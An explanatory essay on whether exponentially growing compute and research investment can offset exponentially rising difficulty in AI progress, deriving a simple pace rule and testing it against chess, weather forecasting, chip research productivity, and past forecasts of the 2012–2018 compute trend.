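# Whether growing investment can offset exponentially harder problems in AI progress

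## The argument and its arithmetic

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved in large part because developers have used more compute, the calculation used to train, run and experiment with AI systems. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. On many measures of ability, each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the last, so the compute needed for further progress grows exponentially. The resources going into AI are also growing exponentially. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that tracks what goes into AI systems, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in total.

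Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress will slow, hold steady or speed up if problems become exponentially harder while investment grows exponentially. Under one simple assumption, the two exponentials cancel, so progress holds a steady pace as long as resources keep growing at the same rate, and slows when their growth slows. People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about whether the assumption is right and how long the growth can last.

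### The pace rule

In this argument, a step is a fixed gain on a stated measure of progress, such as ten points on an index or one doubling of the length of task that a system can complete. Each step needs *c* times the resources of the previous one. "Exponentially harder" means only that *c* is a constant greater than one.

Now let resources grow by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years they stand at *g*^*t* times their starting level, and reaching the *n*th step takes *c*^*n* times that level. Developers reach it when *g*^*t* = *c*^*n*. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the pace rule:

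steps per year = log *g* / log *c*

Nothing on the right-hand side changes with time, so the tenth step takes as long as the first, even though it costs vastly more.

Suppose each step of progress requires 10 times the resources of the last. If resources grow 4x a year, a step takes log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years. If they grow 2x a year, it takes about 3.3 years. The pace is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor, so going from 4x to 2x halves the pace, and going from 4x to 1.4x cuts it to a quarter, even though resources still grow 40% a year. Doubling the pace would require growth of 16x a year.

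Computer chess shows where a constant cost ratio can come from. If each player has ten options at every turn, a program that looks four moves ahead must evaluate 10,000 positions, and one that looks six ahead must evaluate a million. Each extra move multiplies the work by ten, however far ahead the program already looks. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. The programs' computing power grew 38% a year. If a step is 242 points and the cost ratio is 10, the pace rule gives 0.14 steps a year, or about 34 Elo points. The programs gained 37.6 points a year.

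The match is close but partly circular, since the 242 and the 37.6 come from the same programs. A somewhat better check uses the estimate of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed that IBM's Deep Blue team made when planning the hardware to beat Garry Kasparov. That gives 28 points a year and leaves nearly 10 of the 37.6 for better algorithms and everything else. Weather forecasting is similar. Doubling the resolution of a forecasting model takes about eight times the computation, and Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the US weather agency's computing power cut the error of its three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. With the agency's computing power growing 48% a year, that rate implies a fall of about 2.5 degrees between 1972 and 2017, compared with an actual fall of 2.8.

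### When exponential growth is not enough

The rule assumes that *g* stays above one and that *c* stays put. Either can fail.

| Cost of each step, relative to the last | Resources | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x every time | grow 4x a year | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 10x every time | grow 2x a year | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 10x every time | flat yearly budget that accumulates; the first step costs one year's budget | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
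| 10x, then 100x, then 1,000x | grow 4x a year | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5 years |

People who predict that AI progress will hit a wall have a flat budget in mind. Problems get harder at the same rate as before, but each step now takes about ten times as long as the one before it. Even this result depends on chips and research findings accumulating from year to year. If a developer has to pay for each training run out of a single year's budget, progress stops once the next step costs more than that budget.

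While budgets grow exponentially, the distinction between a yearly budget and an accumulated stock hardly matters, because both grow at the same rate. At 4x growth a year, the latest budget is three quarters of all spending to date. The distinction matters once growth stops. If a field had been getting a step every 1.7 years and its budget then froze, the next step would take 12 years and the one after that 120.

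In the last row of the table, progress slows even though resources keep growing 4x a year, because the cost ratio itself is rising. Three steps take ten years instead of the five they would take at a constant ratio. To keep to 1.7 years a step, developers would have to raise growth from 4x a year to 16x and then to 64x. Exponential growth in investment can therefore offset a constant cost ratio for as long as the growth lasts, but it can't offset a rising one. Progress would speed up if the cost ratio fell or if resource growth accelerated.

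Problems can also get harder over time, whether or not anyone makes progress. In oil exploration, for example, companies drill the easy sites first. Thompson and colleagues found that 10 times more computing power was associated with a 43-point higher success rate in BP's offshore exploratory drilling, while the success rate at any given level of computing fell by 14 points a year. BP would therefore have had to expand its computing power about 2.1x a year to keep its success rate constant. Its computing power grew about 1.8x a year between 1999 and 2020, which would imply a steep decline in the success rate. I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, because they come from 33 observations of one company, after the researchers dropped three others for thin or suspicious data.

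### What counts as resources

So far "resources" has been a single number, but for AI it is the product of three: dollars spent, the compute each dollar buys (price-performance), and how much each unit of compute achieves, which rises as methods improve (algorithmic efficiency). Dollars times FLOP per dollar gives FLOP. Multiplying that by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, the amount of compute an older method would have needed for the same result.

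Because the quantities multiply, so do their growth factors. Epoch AI has the cost of training growing 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x a year, the latter since 2023. The product is 5.2x, close to the 5x growth in training compute, although the periods don't quite line up. And because logarithms turn products into sums, the pace rule splits into one term for each factor:

steps per year = (log of spending growth + log of price-performance growth + log of efficiency growth) / log *c*

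By this method, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute in the figures above. Epoch AI applied the same method to an earlier set of models, dividing the growth by physical cause into faster chips (1.41x a year), more chips (1.69x) and longer training runs (1.53x). Measured in logarithms, these account for roughly 27%, 41% and 33% of the growth.

Some factors can grow only so far. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to expect that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources, and on current trends leading developers will reach that length around 2027. Training time then stops growing, so its growth factor becomes one. The logarithm of one is zero, so only the other terms contribute to the sum. Developers could make up the loss by buying chips faster.

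Growth in spending is the factor whose end people argue about most. If spending levelled off and price-performance kept improving at 1.49x a year, compute would drive progress at about a quarter of its former pace. But algorithmic efficiency also contributes to progress, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, gives historical efficiency gains of 2–6x a year. With those gains included both before and after spending levels off, progress would slow to between 47% and 64% of its former pace.

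It is much less clear that efficiency would keep improving as before. Algorithms and chips, the two factors that are supposed to keep improving, both depend on research labour. In economists' production functions, labour also multiplies output, but it is raised to a power below one, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the result. (Economists have a separate equation for research output itself.) A flat payroll can't fund an exponentially growing workforce, unless AI systems take over some of the research. Researchers also need compute for experiments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research and development already accounts for most of what AI companies spend on compute.

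*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models that dependence. In the model, investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, and growth in the length of task that AI systems can complete must be proportional to growth in compute. If that is right, gains in algorithmic efficiency can't independently offset a slowdown in compute, and the 47–64% is too optimistic. The model assumes that software improvements alone can't drive a takeoff, so it isn't evidence against one.

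### Linear or exponential?

The same progress can correctly be described as linear or exponential, depending on the unit. Epoch AI reports that the best models have advanced linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. Whitfill and colleagues note that time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. If the time horizon doubles a fixed number of times a year, progress is linear when counted in doublings and exponential when counted in minutes.

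On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, each 400-point gain multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A gain of 37.6 points a year is therefore linear growth in rating but exponential growth in those odds, at about 24% a year.

Thompson and colleagues contrast their results with the power law that economists usually assume, in which output is the input raised to some power. Under a power law, exponential growth in the input produces exponential growth in output, though at a slower rate. In the fields they studied, exponential growth in computing power produced linear gains. The pace rule covers both cases. Resources must grow by a constant factor for each *doubling* of output under a power law, and for each *added unit* of output under a logarithmic relation. Neither relation measures how useful a step is, so predicting what 14 more points will do to the labour market requires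 other evidence.

Some of the disagreement is about facts, though. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises exponentially at first, then roughly linearly, then flattens. The paper places recent models in the linear part. If the time horizon now grows by a fixed number of minutes a year, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With compute growing steadily, the cost ratio then rises, which is the case in which exponential investment fails. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the dataset is small enough that the fit is in-sample, and a sigmoid looks almost exactly like an exponential until well into the bend. Models released since the paper appeared in February 2026 provide an out-of-sample test.

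### Nesov's statement and the replies

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the argument. Progress is logarithmic in resources and resources grow exponentially with time, so progress is linear in time and slows only as resource growth slows. He stresses that strongly diminishing returns are different from a plateau. After funding stops growing, chips still get cheaper, so progress continues at a slower linear rate.

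One reader replied that AI progress is exponential in a natural sense, since its economic impact grows exponentially. Nesov answered that revenue from any new technology grows exponentially at first, so this is little evidence about AI in particular. Another reader pointed to industries in which costs fall by some factor with every doubling of cumulative production, which is how solar power became viable. Nesov largely accepted the comparison. His revised view is that logarithmic improvement is fairly ordinary, and that AI is unusual because it runs on an input whose price-performance improves much faster than the economy grows.

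He quantified the argument in a 2025 post, *Slowdown After 2028*. The compute of leading training systems was growing about 3.55x a year. Without growth in funding, it would grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4x a year. Comparing the logarithms of the two rates, that is 3.7 times slower, so repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years. These figures cover raw compute and exclude algorithmic efficiency, so they describe a slowdown in one input and are not a forecast of capability.

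One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* calculated the growth rate from chip production and hardware efficiency instead of dollars, got 1.56x a year, and concluded that the slowdown would be closer to 2.8 times. Nesov, allowing for slow growth in investment, moved his date for the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to about 2045. Another reader argued that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn to use bigger systems and algorithmic progress has some momentum. A year-by-year check of the pace rule against history could therefore miss a slowdown already on its way. Another objection was that chip improvements depend on research budgets that chip sales pay for, so flat spending might end the 1.4x improvement as well. Nesov agreed that the slowdown would then be worse than his post describes.

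*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more sweeping objection. It argues that compute, algorithms and data will each hit limits, and that a single limit is enough to end exponential growth. Its example is sorting algorithms, which made big gains between 1956 and 1959 and only small ones later. A commenter replied that scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute) describe one particular algorithm, so they can't show where algorithmic progress ends. Humans learn from far less data than language models do, which suggests that better algorithms exist. The post's author conceded that the argument about algorithms was the weakest part.

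Whether one limit is enough to stop progress depends on whether the inputs can replace each other. In the product above they can, so a factor that stops growing removes only its own contribution to growth. But if a model can't improve without new data, however much compute and ingenuity its developers add, then running out of data stops progress. The pace rule can't be used to determine which case applies to AI.

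Testing the rule on a case requires the cost ratio for a stated step, along with the growth of resources and the observed pace of progress over the same period. The cost ratio should be measured independently of the pace, because a ratio calculated from the observed pace and the growth of resources would make the rule fit every history, even those where it is wrong. The US weather agency, for example, can measure the ratio by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours and checking how much the forecast improves.

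## Computer chips and other fields where research became harder

Few fields can measure their cost ratio as directly as a weather agency can. Most technologies improve through research, so economists compare how fast a technology improves with how much research goes into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues made this comparison in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole US economy. In nearly every case, research effort grew much faster than the rate of improvement.

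### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers improve a product by 10% a year and it later takes 200 to achieve the same rate, research productivity has halved. They count a fixed percentage improvement as one "idea", so they are testing whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

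They count researchers by dividing research and development (R&D) spending by the average income of US men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, even if some of it went on equipment. Dividing by wages also helps adjust for differences in talent. If a growing field runs out of the most talented people and hires others at lower salaries, the new hires count for less.

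Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is a growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding, which this section uses for all growth rates. Research effort at chip makers and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The published version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues (2020), also gives an increase of more than 18-fold since the early 1970s.

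The 18-fold figure depends on whose research is counted. The rise is 8-fold when Bloom and colleagues weight each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold under a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's R&D in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a very large company.

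"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year, and doesn't measure the growth year by year. This is reasonable for showing that research productivity fell, because any slowdown in Moore's Law would make the fall larger. But it means the study can't show when the trend weakened, or by how much.

The other fields vary more.

| Field and period | Research effort | Research productivity |
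|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | up 18x | down 18x |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | up 23x | down 52x |
| Corn, including crop protection, 1969–2009 | up 5.3x | down 12x |
| Cotton, including crop protection, 1969–2009 | up 1.7x | up about 1.7x |
| New drugs approved in the US, 1970–2014 | up 9x | down 5x |
| Heart disease, counting clinical trials, 1968–2011 | up 24x | down 25x |
| Whole US economy, since the 1930s | up 23x | down 41x |

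Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research productivity for corn fell much less if research on herbicides and pesticides is counted along with research on seeds, and for cotton it rose under this broader definition.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by the number of publications or clinical trials, and output by the years of life saved as death rates fall. The years of life saved per cancer trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. The size of the decline depends on the measure of effort here too. From 1975 to 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell by a factor of 4.8 when effort is measured in trials, but by a factor of only 1.2 when it is measured in publications.

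Bloom and colleagues also find that research productivity has fallen across the US economy as a whole. This wider measure matters because inventors could offset diminishing returns on one product by creating new ones, for example by developing electricity when steam power gets harder to improve. The measure is based on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Its growth rate has fallen by a bit less than half since the 1930s, despite the 23-fold rise in research effort. They estimate that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

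Ideas can get harder to find without progress stagnating, as the Progress Forum essay *Draft for comment* points out. Whether progress stagnates depends on how fast research effort grows and how much harder each step is than the last. Some people read the growing difficulty as a forecast of stagnation. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes how the progress studies movement grew partly in response, looking for ways to fund research better and make it more efficient.

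### Jones's equation

Charles Jones, one of the study's authors, helped develop a class of growth models that make this dependence exact. In a general form, they have technology improving according to

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and d*A*/d*t* is how much it rises per year. *E* is research input, here the effective number of researchers, and the constant *k* sets the units. *λ* measures how much progress increases when more people work at the same time. If *λ* is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and if it is below one, progress less than doubles, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. *β* measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If *β* is zero, a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever.

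Dividing both sides by *A* gives technology's growth rate, *g*_A:

*g*_A = *k* × *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

For this to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same rate. If research input grows at a rate *g*_E, the top grows at *λg*_E, while the bottom grows at *βg*_A. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

*g*_A = (*λ*/*β*) × *g*_E

As long as research input grows at a constant rate, technology's growth rate settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate, wherever it started. If technology is growing faster than that, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and growth slows; if it is growing more slowly, growth picks up.

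This is the pace rule with a doubling of *A* as the step. Each doubling multiplies *A*^*β* by 2^*β*, so research input must rise by a factor of 2^(*β*/*λ*) to keep the growth rate the same. Using that factor as the cost ratio in the pace rule gives (*λ*/*β*) × *g*_E / log 2 doublings a year, where log is the natural logarithm. A technology that grows at *g*_A doubles *g*_A / log 2 times a year, so the two formulas agree.

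Research input for chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7% a year. Bloom and colleagues set *λ* to one and estimate *β* at 0.2, so the equation gives an improvement rate of 6.7% / 0.2, or about 34% a year, which is a doubling every two years. The match with Moore's Law isn't evidence for the equation, because *β* comes from the same data. Each doubling needed 2^0.2 times as much research as the last, or about 15% more. If research input had grown half as fast, chips would eventually have doubled every four years.

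Bloom and colleagues defend setting *λ* to one partly because there is no consensus on its value, and partly because dividing by wages already adjusts for less talented hires. The choice hardly matters while research input grows steadily, because the ratio of *λ* to *β* stays the same. With *λ* at 0.75, for example, the same data imply a *β* of about 0.15.

The choice of *λ* matters more once research effort stops growing. If the chip industry had frozen its effort, the equation implies that the growth rate of transistor counts would have taken about 15 years to halve with *λ* at one, and about 20 years with *λ* at 0.75. The decline is slow because effort had been growing only 6.7% a year, so each year's research added little to the total already done. In a field whose research input had been growing 4x a year, a freeze would halve the growth rate in about nine months. So even if the chip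 industry is a good guide to AI progress while resources grow, it is a poor guide to how quickly that progress would slow after a freeze.

Chips were also an unusually easy case. The estimate of *β* for the whole economy is 3.4, which makes the cost ratio for doubling productivity about 10.6, compared with 1.15 for doubling the number of transistors. Yet research productivity fell slightly faster in chips (6.8% a year) than in the whole economy (a little over 5%). Bloom and colleagues attribute this to faster growth in chip research. Demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept hiring researchers, which pushed technology forward and made the next improvement harder. So research productivity can fall rapidly because a field is advancing very quickly, not only because it is running out of ideas.

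### Why the chip trend weakened

Rising research effort sustained Moore's Law for decades, but it is less clear whether or when the trend broke. Bloom and colleagues, whose data end in 2014, note that people always seem to be discussing a slowdown in Moore's Law, though they acknowledge a recent shift in chip design from speed to saving energy. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) report in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* that many researchers believe Moore's Law has slowed, though some disagree. Their data on computing prices are consistent with a slowdown.

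Neither study estimates how much of the weakening comes from physical limits and how much from slower growth in research effort. In Jones's equation, slower growth in effort lowers *g*_E, while a physical limit raises *β*, so that the effort needed for each doubling is a larger multiple of the effort needed for the one before.

The two causes would also produce different patterns over time. Suppose growth in chip research had suddenly halved, with *β* unchanged and *λ* at one. The doubling time would have risen from 2 years to about 2.3 after five years and 2.6 after ten, eventually approaching 4. Even if research effort had stopped growing entirely, the doubling time would have reached only about 2.7 years after five years. If it rose much faster than that, slower hiring can't be the main explanation, unless companies cut their research outright. A gradual slowdown could come from either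 cause. The two can also reinforce each other, since companies have less reason to expand research when each improvement costs more.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research input may have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity growth over the previous fifteen years, but they don't test this.

### What depends on the measure of output

An essay in an OECD book uses crop yields to explain one of the main disagreements about these results. Suppose a constant research effort adds the same number of bushels per acre every year. As yields rise, that addition becomes a smaller percentage, so growth might slow from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, ideas have become harder to find. Others would say that nothing has changed, since the same effort still adds the same number of bushels.

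The choice of measure can even reverse the result. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore added more than 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971, so by that measure chip research became much easier.

Bloom and colleagues usually measure progress in percentages because, in standard models of economic growth, constant growth in income per person requires a constant percentage improvement in technology. For medicine they count years of life saved instead, because US life expectancy has risen in a straight line since 1950, by about 1.8 years a decade.

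Even when everyone measures progress in percentages, *β* depends on the unit. A chip of fixed size fits four times as many transistors when each one is half as wide. An engineer who measured progress by transistor width would therefore see half the growth rate and get a *β* of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The 18-fold rise in effort would be the same, and so would the forecast date of the next doubling in transistor count. The unit affects whether the overall trend looks like steady progress, decline or acceleration, but not how much effort a particular step takes.

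François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a well-known 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that AI systems that improve themselves won't produce runaway growth. His main precedent is science, which already improves its own tools and so should be speeding up if self-improvement leads to explosions. But in his view, physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, mathematics isn't advancing much faster than it did in 1920, and medicine has improved linearly for decades. He attributes this to bottlenecks and diminishing returns. For example, as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. His disagreement with people who expect runaway growth is partly about the units used to measure progress.

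Together with the growth in the number of researchers, this leads to the claim that science uses exponentially more resources to produce linear output. The pace rule predicts this when the cost ratio is constant and each discovery of a given importance counts as one step.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had claimed that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice, and Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world GDP refutes this. He argued that the economy has bottlenecks too, but people find ways around them, or it would have run out of wheat in the Middle Ages. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blamed this on human bureaucracies getting in their own way and didn't expect it to apply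 to a single unified agent. He also argued that human brains can't grow to hold everything that science discovers, and that every new researcher has to start learning from scratch.

The GDP graph is good evidence against the claim that exponential progress never happens. It is weaker evidence against diminishing returns, because US research effort had to rise 23-fold just to keep the growth rate roughly level. Chollet's evidence from physics relies on judgments about how important each discovery is, and abilities can grow exponentially even if the number of discoveries grows linearly, as with time horizons.

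Yudkowsky and Chollet also disagree about whether machines would face the same returns to research as people, and choosing a unit doesn't settle that. Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster might speed up progress 50-fold, even without faster computers for their experiments, and that making the computers 1,000 times faster instead would speed it up at most 5-fold. If these relationships are power laws, progress scales with thinking speed to the power of 0.57 and with computer speed to the power of at most 0.23. So even Yudkowsky assumed strongly diminishing returns to each input on its own. He expected fast progress because the inputs could grow enormously. The history of science Chollet cites provides little evidence about that case, because no past field could speed up its researchers 1,000-fold.

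### Measuring it in machine learning

*Are models getting harder to find?*, a 2020 study by Tamay Besiroglu, applied the research-productivity approach to machine learning. According to Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Besiroglu measured effort by counting how many different people had published on each topic in two large databases of research papers. He measured progress with standard benchmarks, including 56 measures in computer vision alone, such as accuracy at classifying the images in a fixed dataset. He then estimated research productivity with a statistical model. The number of researchers rose with no visible increase in the rate of progress, so each researcher was contributing less.

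The direction of this result is believable, but its size is hard to interpret. An author count gives the same weight to a full-time researcher and a student who helped with one paper, and it leaves out compute. If compute per researcher was rising, total research input grew even faster than the number of authors, and its productivity fell by more than the author count suggests. Benchmark accuracy is also hard to interpret because it can't exceed 100%. A system that goes from 98% to 99% has gained one point but halved its errors, so whether progress slowed depends on which measure is used.

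*Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for a possible cause and found what its author considers decent evidence that the burden of knowledge in AI is rising, meaning that researchers have to learn more before they can contribute something new. The post adds that a field can offset this by putting more resources into research.

Douglas and Verstyuk include both researchers and compute, and cover about five decades. In their model,

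output = productivity × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

They measure compute by adding up US investment in computers, converting it into FLOP per second at each year's prices and subtracting depreciation. They measure research labor by the number of people in the US who work as computer scientists or systems analysts. Their six measures of output are AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings, one language benchmark, one image benchmark and an index they built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets.

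The exponents come from income shares and were not chosen to fit this history. In economic theory, each input's exponent equals its share of income under competition. About 80% of income in the US research-services industry goes to employees, which leaves an exponent of 0.2 for compute. If compute doubles every two years, this exponent implies that output doubles every ten years, which is how fast AI papers and patents have grown. The model fits papers and patents fairly well and the benchmarks somewhat less well.

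However, the simple version of this explanation, in which compute accounts for the whole ten-year doubling, leaves no room for a contribution from workforce growth, even though researchers have by far the larger exponent. A workforce that grew 5% a year would by itself add 4% a year to output. Research productivity may have been falling at the same time. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that it fluctuates around a fixed level, but papers and patents mostly exceed the model's predictions in the early decades and usually fall short of them in the last one, as they would if productivity were falling.

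The benchmarks show the opposite pattern. The index of machine-learning results doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers do over the full period. Douglas and Verstyuk's main explanation is that AI's share of all computing, which their model holds constant, has risen. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They point out that AI's share can't exceed 100%, so its growth can't make up for slower improvement in chips forever.

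The same problem affects their count of researchers. Most computer scientists and systems analysts don't work on AI. This doesn't matter if AI's share of them is constant, but if that share has risen, the study understates both the growth in AI research effort and the fall in research productivity. Papers and patents are also doubtful measures of output, since a field that hires more people will publish more papers even if it learns nothing new. A boom in AI publishing would count as rising input in Besiroglu's study but as progress in Douglas and Verstyuk's.

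## The compute trend of 2012 to 2018 and the forecasts that it would end

Compute is much easier to count than research effort. Anyone who knows a system's design, or how many chips trained it and for how long, can estimate how many operations the training took. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), a post usually known as "AI and Compute", gives such estimates for prominent AI systems from 2012 onwards. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5x a year.

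Many people who wrote about this trend expected it to end within a decade because it would become unaffordable. They disagreed about what would then happen to AI progress, and enough time has passed to check most of their predictions.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI chose 15 fairly well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were published with enough detail to estimate it. They ranged from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that popularised deep learning, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

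For most systems, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications in one training example and multiplied by the number of examples the system processed. For the rest, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and running time, assuming that GPUs (graphics processors, which suit the arithmetic of neural networks) reached a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five to six days, the two methods give 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or roughly 10^20 FLOP. OpenAI thought its estimates could be off by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a 300,000-fold rise and mattered much less than the choice of systems.

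Faster chips explain only part of the growth. Between 2012 and 2014, most of these systems trained on one to eight GPUs, and over the next two years large projects used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods and Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) let researchers use many more chips at once. OpenAI concluded that the trend came mainly from researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. In a later addendum covering 1959 to 2012, it found that compute had doubled about every two years, close to Moore's Law.

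OpenAI saw the trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. In many areas, more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. The hardware behind the largest runs had cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Cost and physics would eventually stop the trend, but OpenAI thought it was a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon.

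### Opposite conclusions from the same trend

Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the same numbers were, if anything, bad news for people expecting powerful AI soon. If the improvement people had already seen in AI had taken far more compute than they realised, they had been overestimating both what compute achieves and how long compute could keep growing. Progress would then probably slow fairly soon, at a level of ability that would disappoint people.

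The pace rule makes the first half of this argument exact. Suppose someone assumed that compute for AI doubled every two years, as under Moore's Law, and then learned that it doubled every 3.4 months. The logarithm of the growth factor is about seven times larger than they thought. Since the observed pace of progress hasn't changed, the logarithm of the cost ratio must also be about seven times larger. A year of progress that seemed to need 1.4 times as much compute as the year before actually needed 11.5 times as much. If compute growth fell back to Moore's Law and nothing else made up for it, progress would slow to about a seventh of its former pace.

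Garfinkel considered this the default interpretation, because people see rapidly rising inputs as a bad sign in nearly every other field, including drugs and computer chips. He thought anyone who treated AI differently needed a clear reason. He also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects. The trend has little bearing on progress if progress depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

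One possible reason to treat AI differently is that human-level ability might require some fixed amount of compute, which faster growth would reach sooner. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that amount by taking estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain and multiplying them by 18 years. The median estimate gives about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within three and a half years. A system with that much compute should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can, if it also has data and built-in knowledge similar to a person's and an equally efficient learning algorithm. But the estimates he drew on ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AI had already passed, to 70 trillion, which was decades away.

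Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make this argument convincing. It requires an estimate of the threshold that doesn't rely on AI's track record, and a reason to think that compute is nearly all that's missing. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to judge the distance to human-level AI. When people learned how much compute past results had taken, those who extrapolated from the results had reason to forecast human-level AI later, while those who judged the distance by the brain's computation had reason to forecast it sooner.

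### How long could anyone pay for it?

Carey also calculated when the trend would become unaffordable. Compute was growing roughly tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on whether he used the long-run trend or the recent one. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He set the upper limit at 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, because the Manhattan Project had cost about that share at its peak. At that rate, the cost would rise from $10 million to $200 billion in five or six years.

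A technology company willing to spend $20 billion would have to stop a little over a year earlier. If new hardware made compute 1,000 times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three or four years. Carey's overall range was 3.5 to 10 years, and he stressed that these were upper bounds. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years with proven hardware alone, but Carey's estimates implied that private companies would have to stop before then.

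Bergal (2020), in *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, made a simpler version of the calculation, which assumes that all growth in compute comes from higher spending. Spending can rise 20,000-fold, from $10 million to $200 billion. If it grows 11.5-fold a year, it reaches that limit in about four years (log 20,000 / log 11.5 ≈ 4.1). An experiment that cost $10 million in 2018 would be followed by one costing $115 million in 2019, then $1.3 billion in 2020, $15 billion in 2021 and $175 billion in 2022. After that, almost all further growth would have to come from cheaper compute.

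Bergal didn't think cheaper compute could sustain the trend. Price-performance had improved by about 1.2x a year between 2012 and 2016, and by 1.5x to 3x a year after companies began designing chips for deep learning. Even an improvement of 3x a year would account for less than half of the growth in compute on a log scale. Gains from specialisation are also limited, because it redesigns a chip for one task without fundamentally advancing the technology.

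Bergal therefore expected compute growth to slow, but was unsure whether AI progress would slow much too, because better algorithms might compensate. Bergal called this a harder question than whether compute growth would slow.

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an optimistic LessWrong post from the same year, agrees that the 3.4-month doubling couldn't last but predicts that the largest training runs would cost $1–10 billion by 2030, up from a few million. Together with hardware 8 to 13 times better, that implies compute growth of about 2.5x to 3.2x a year.

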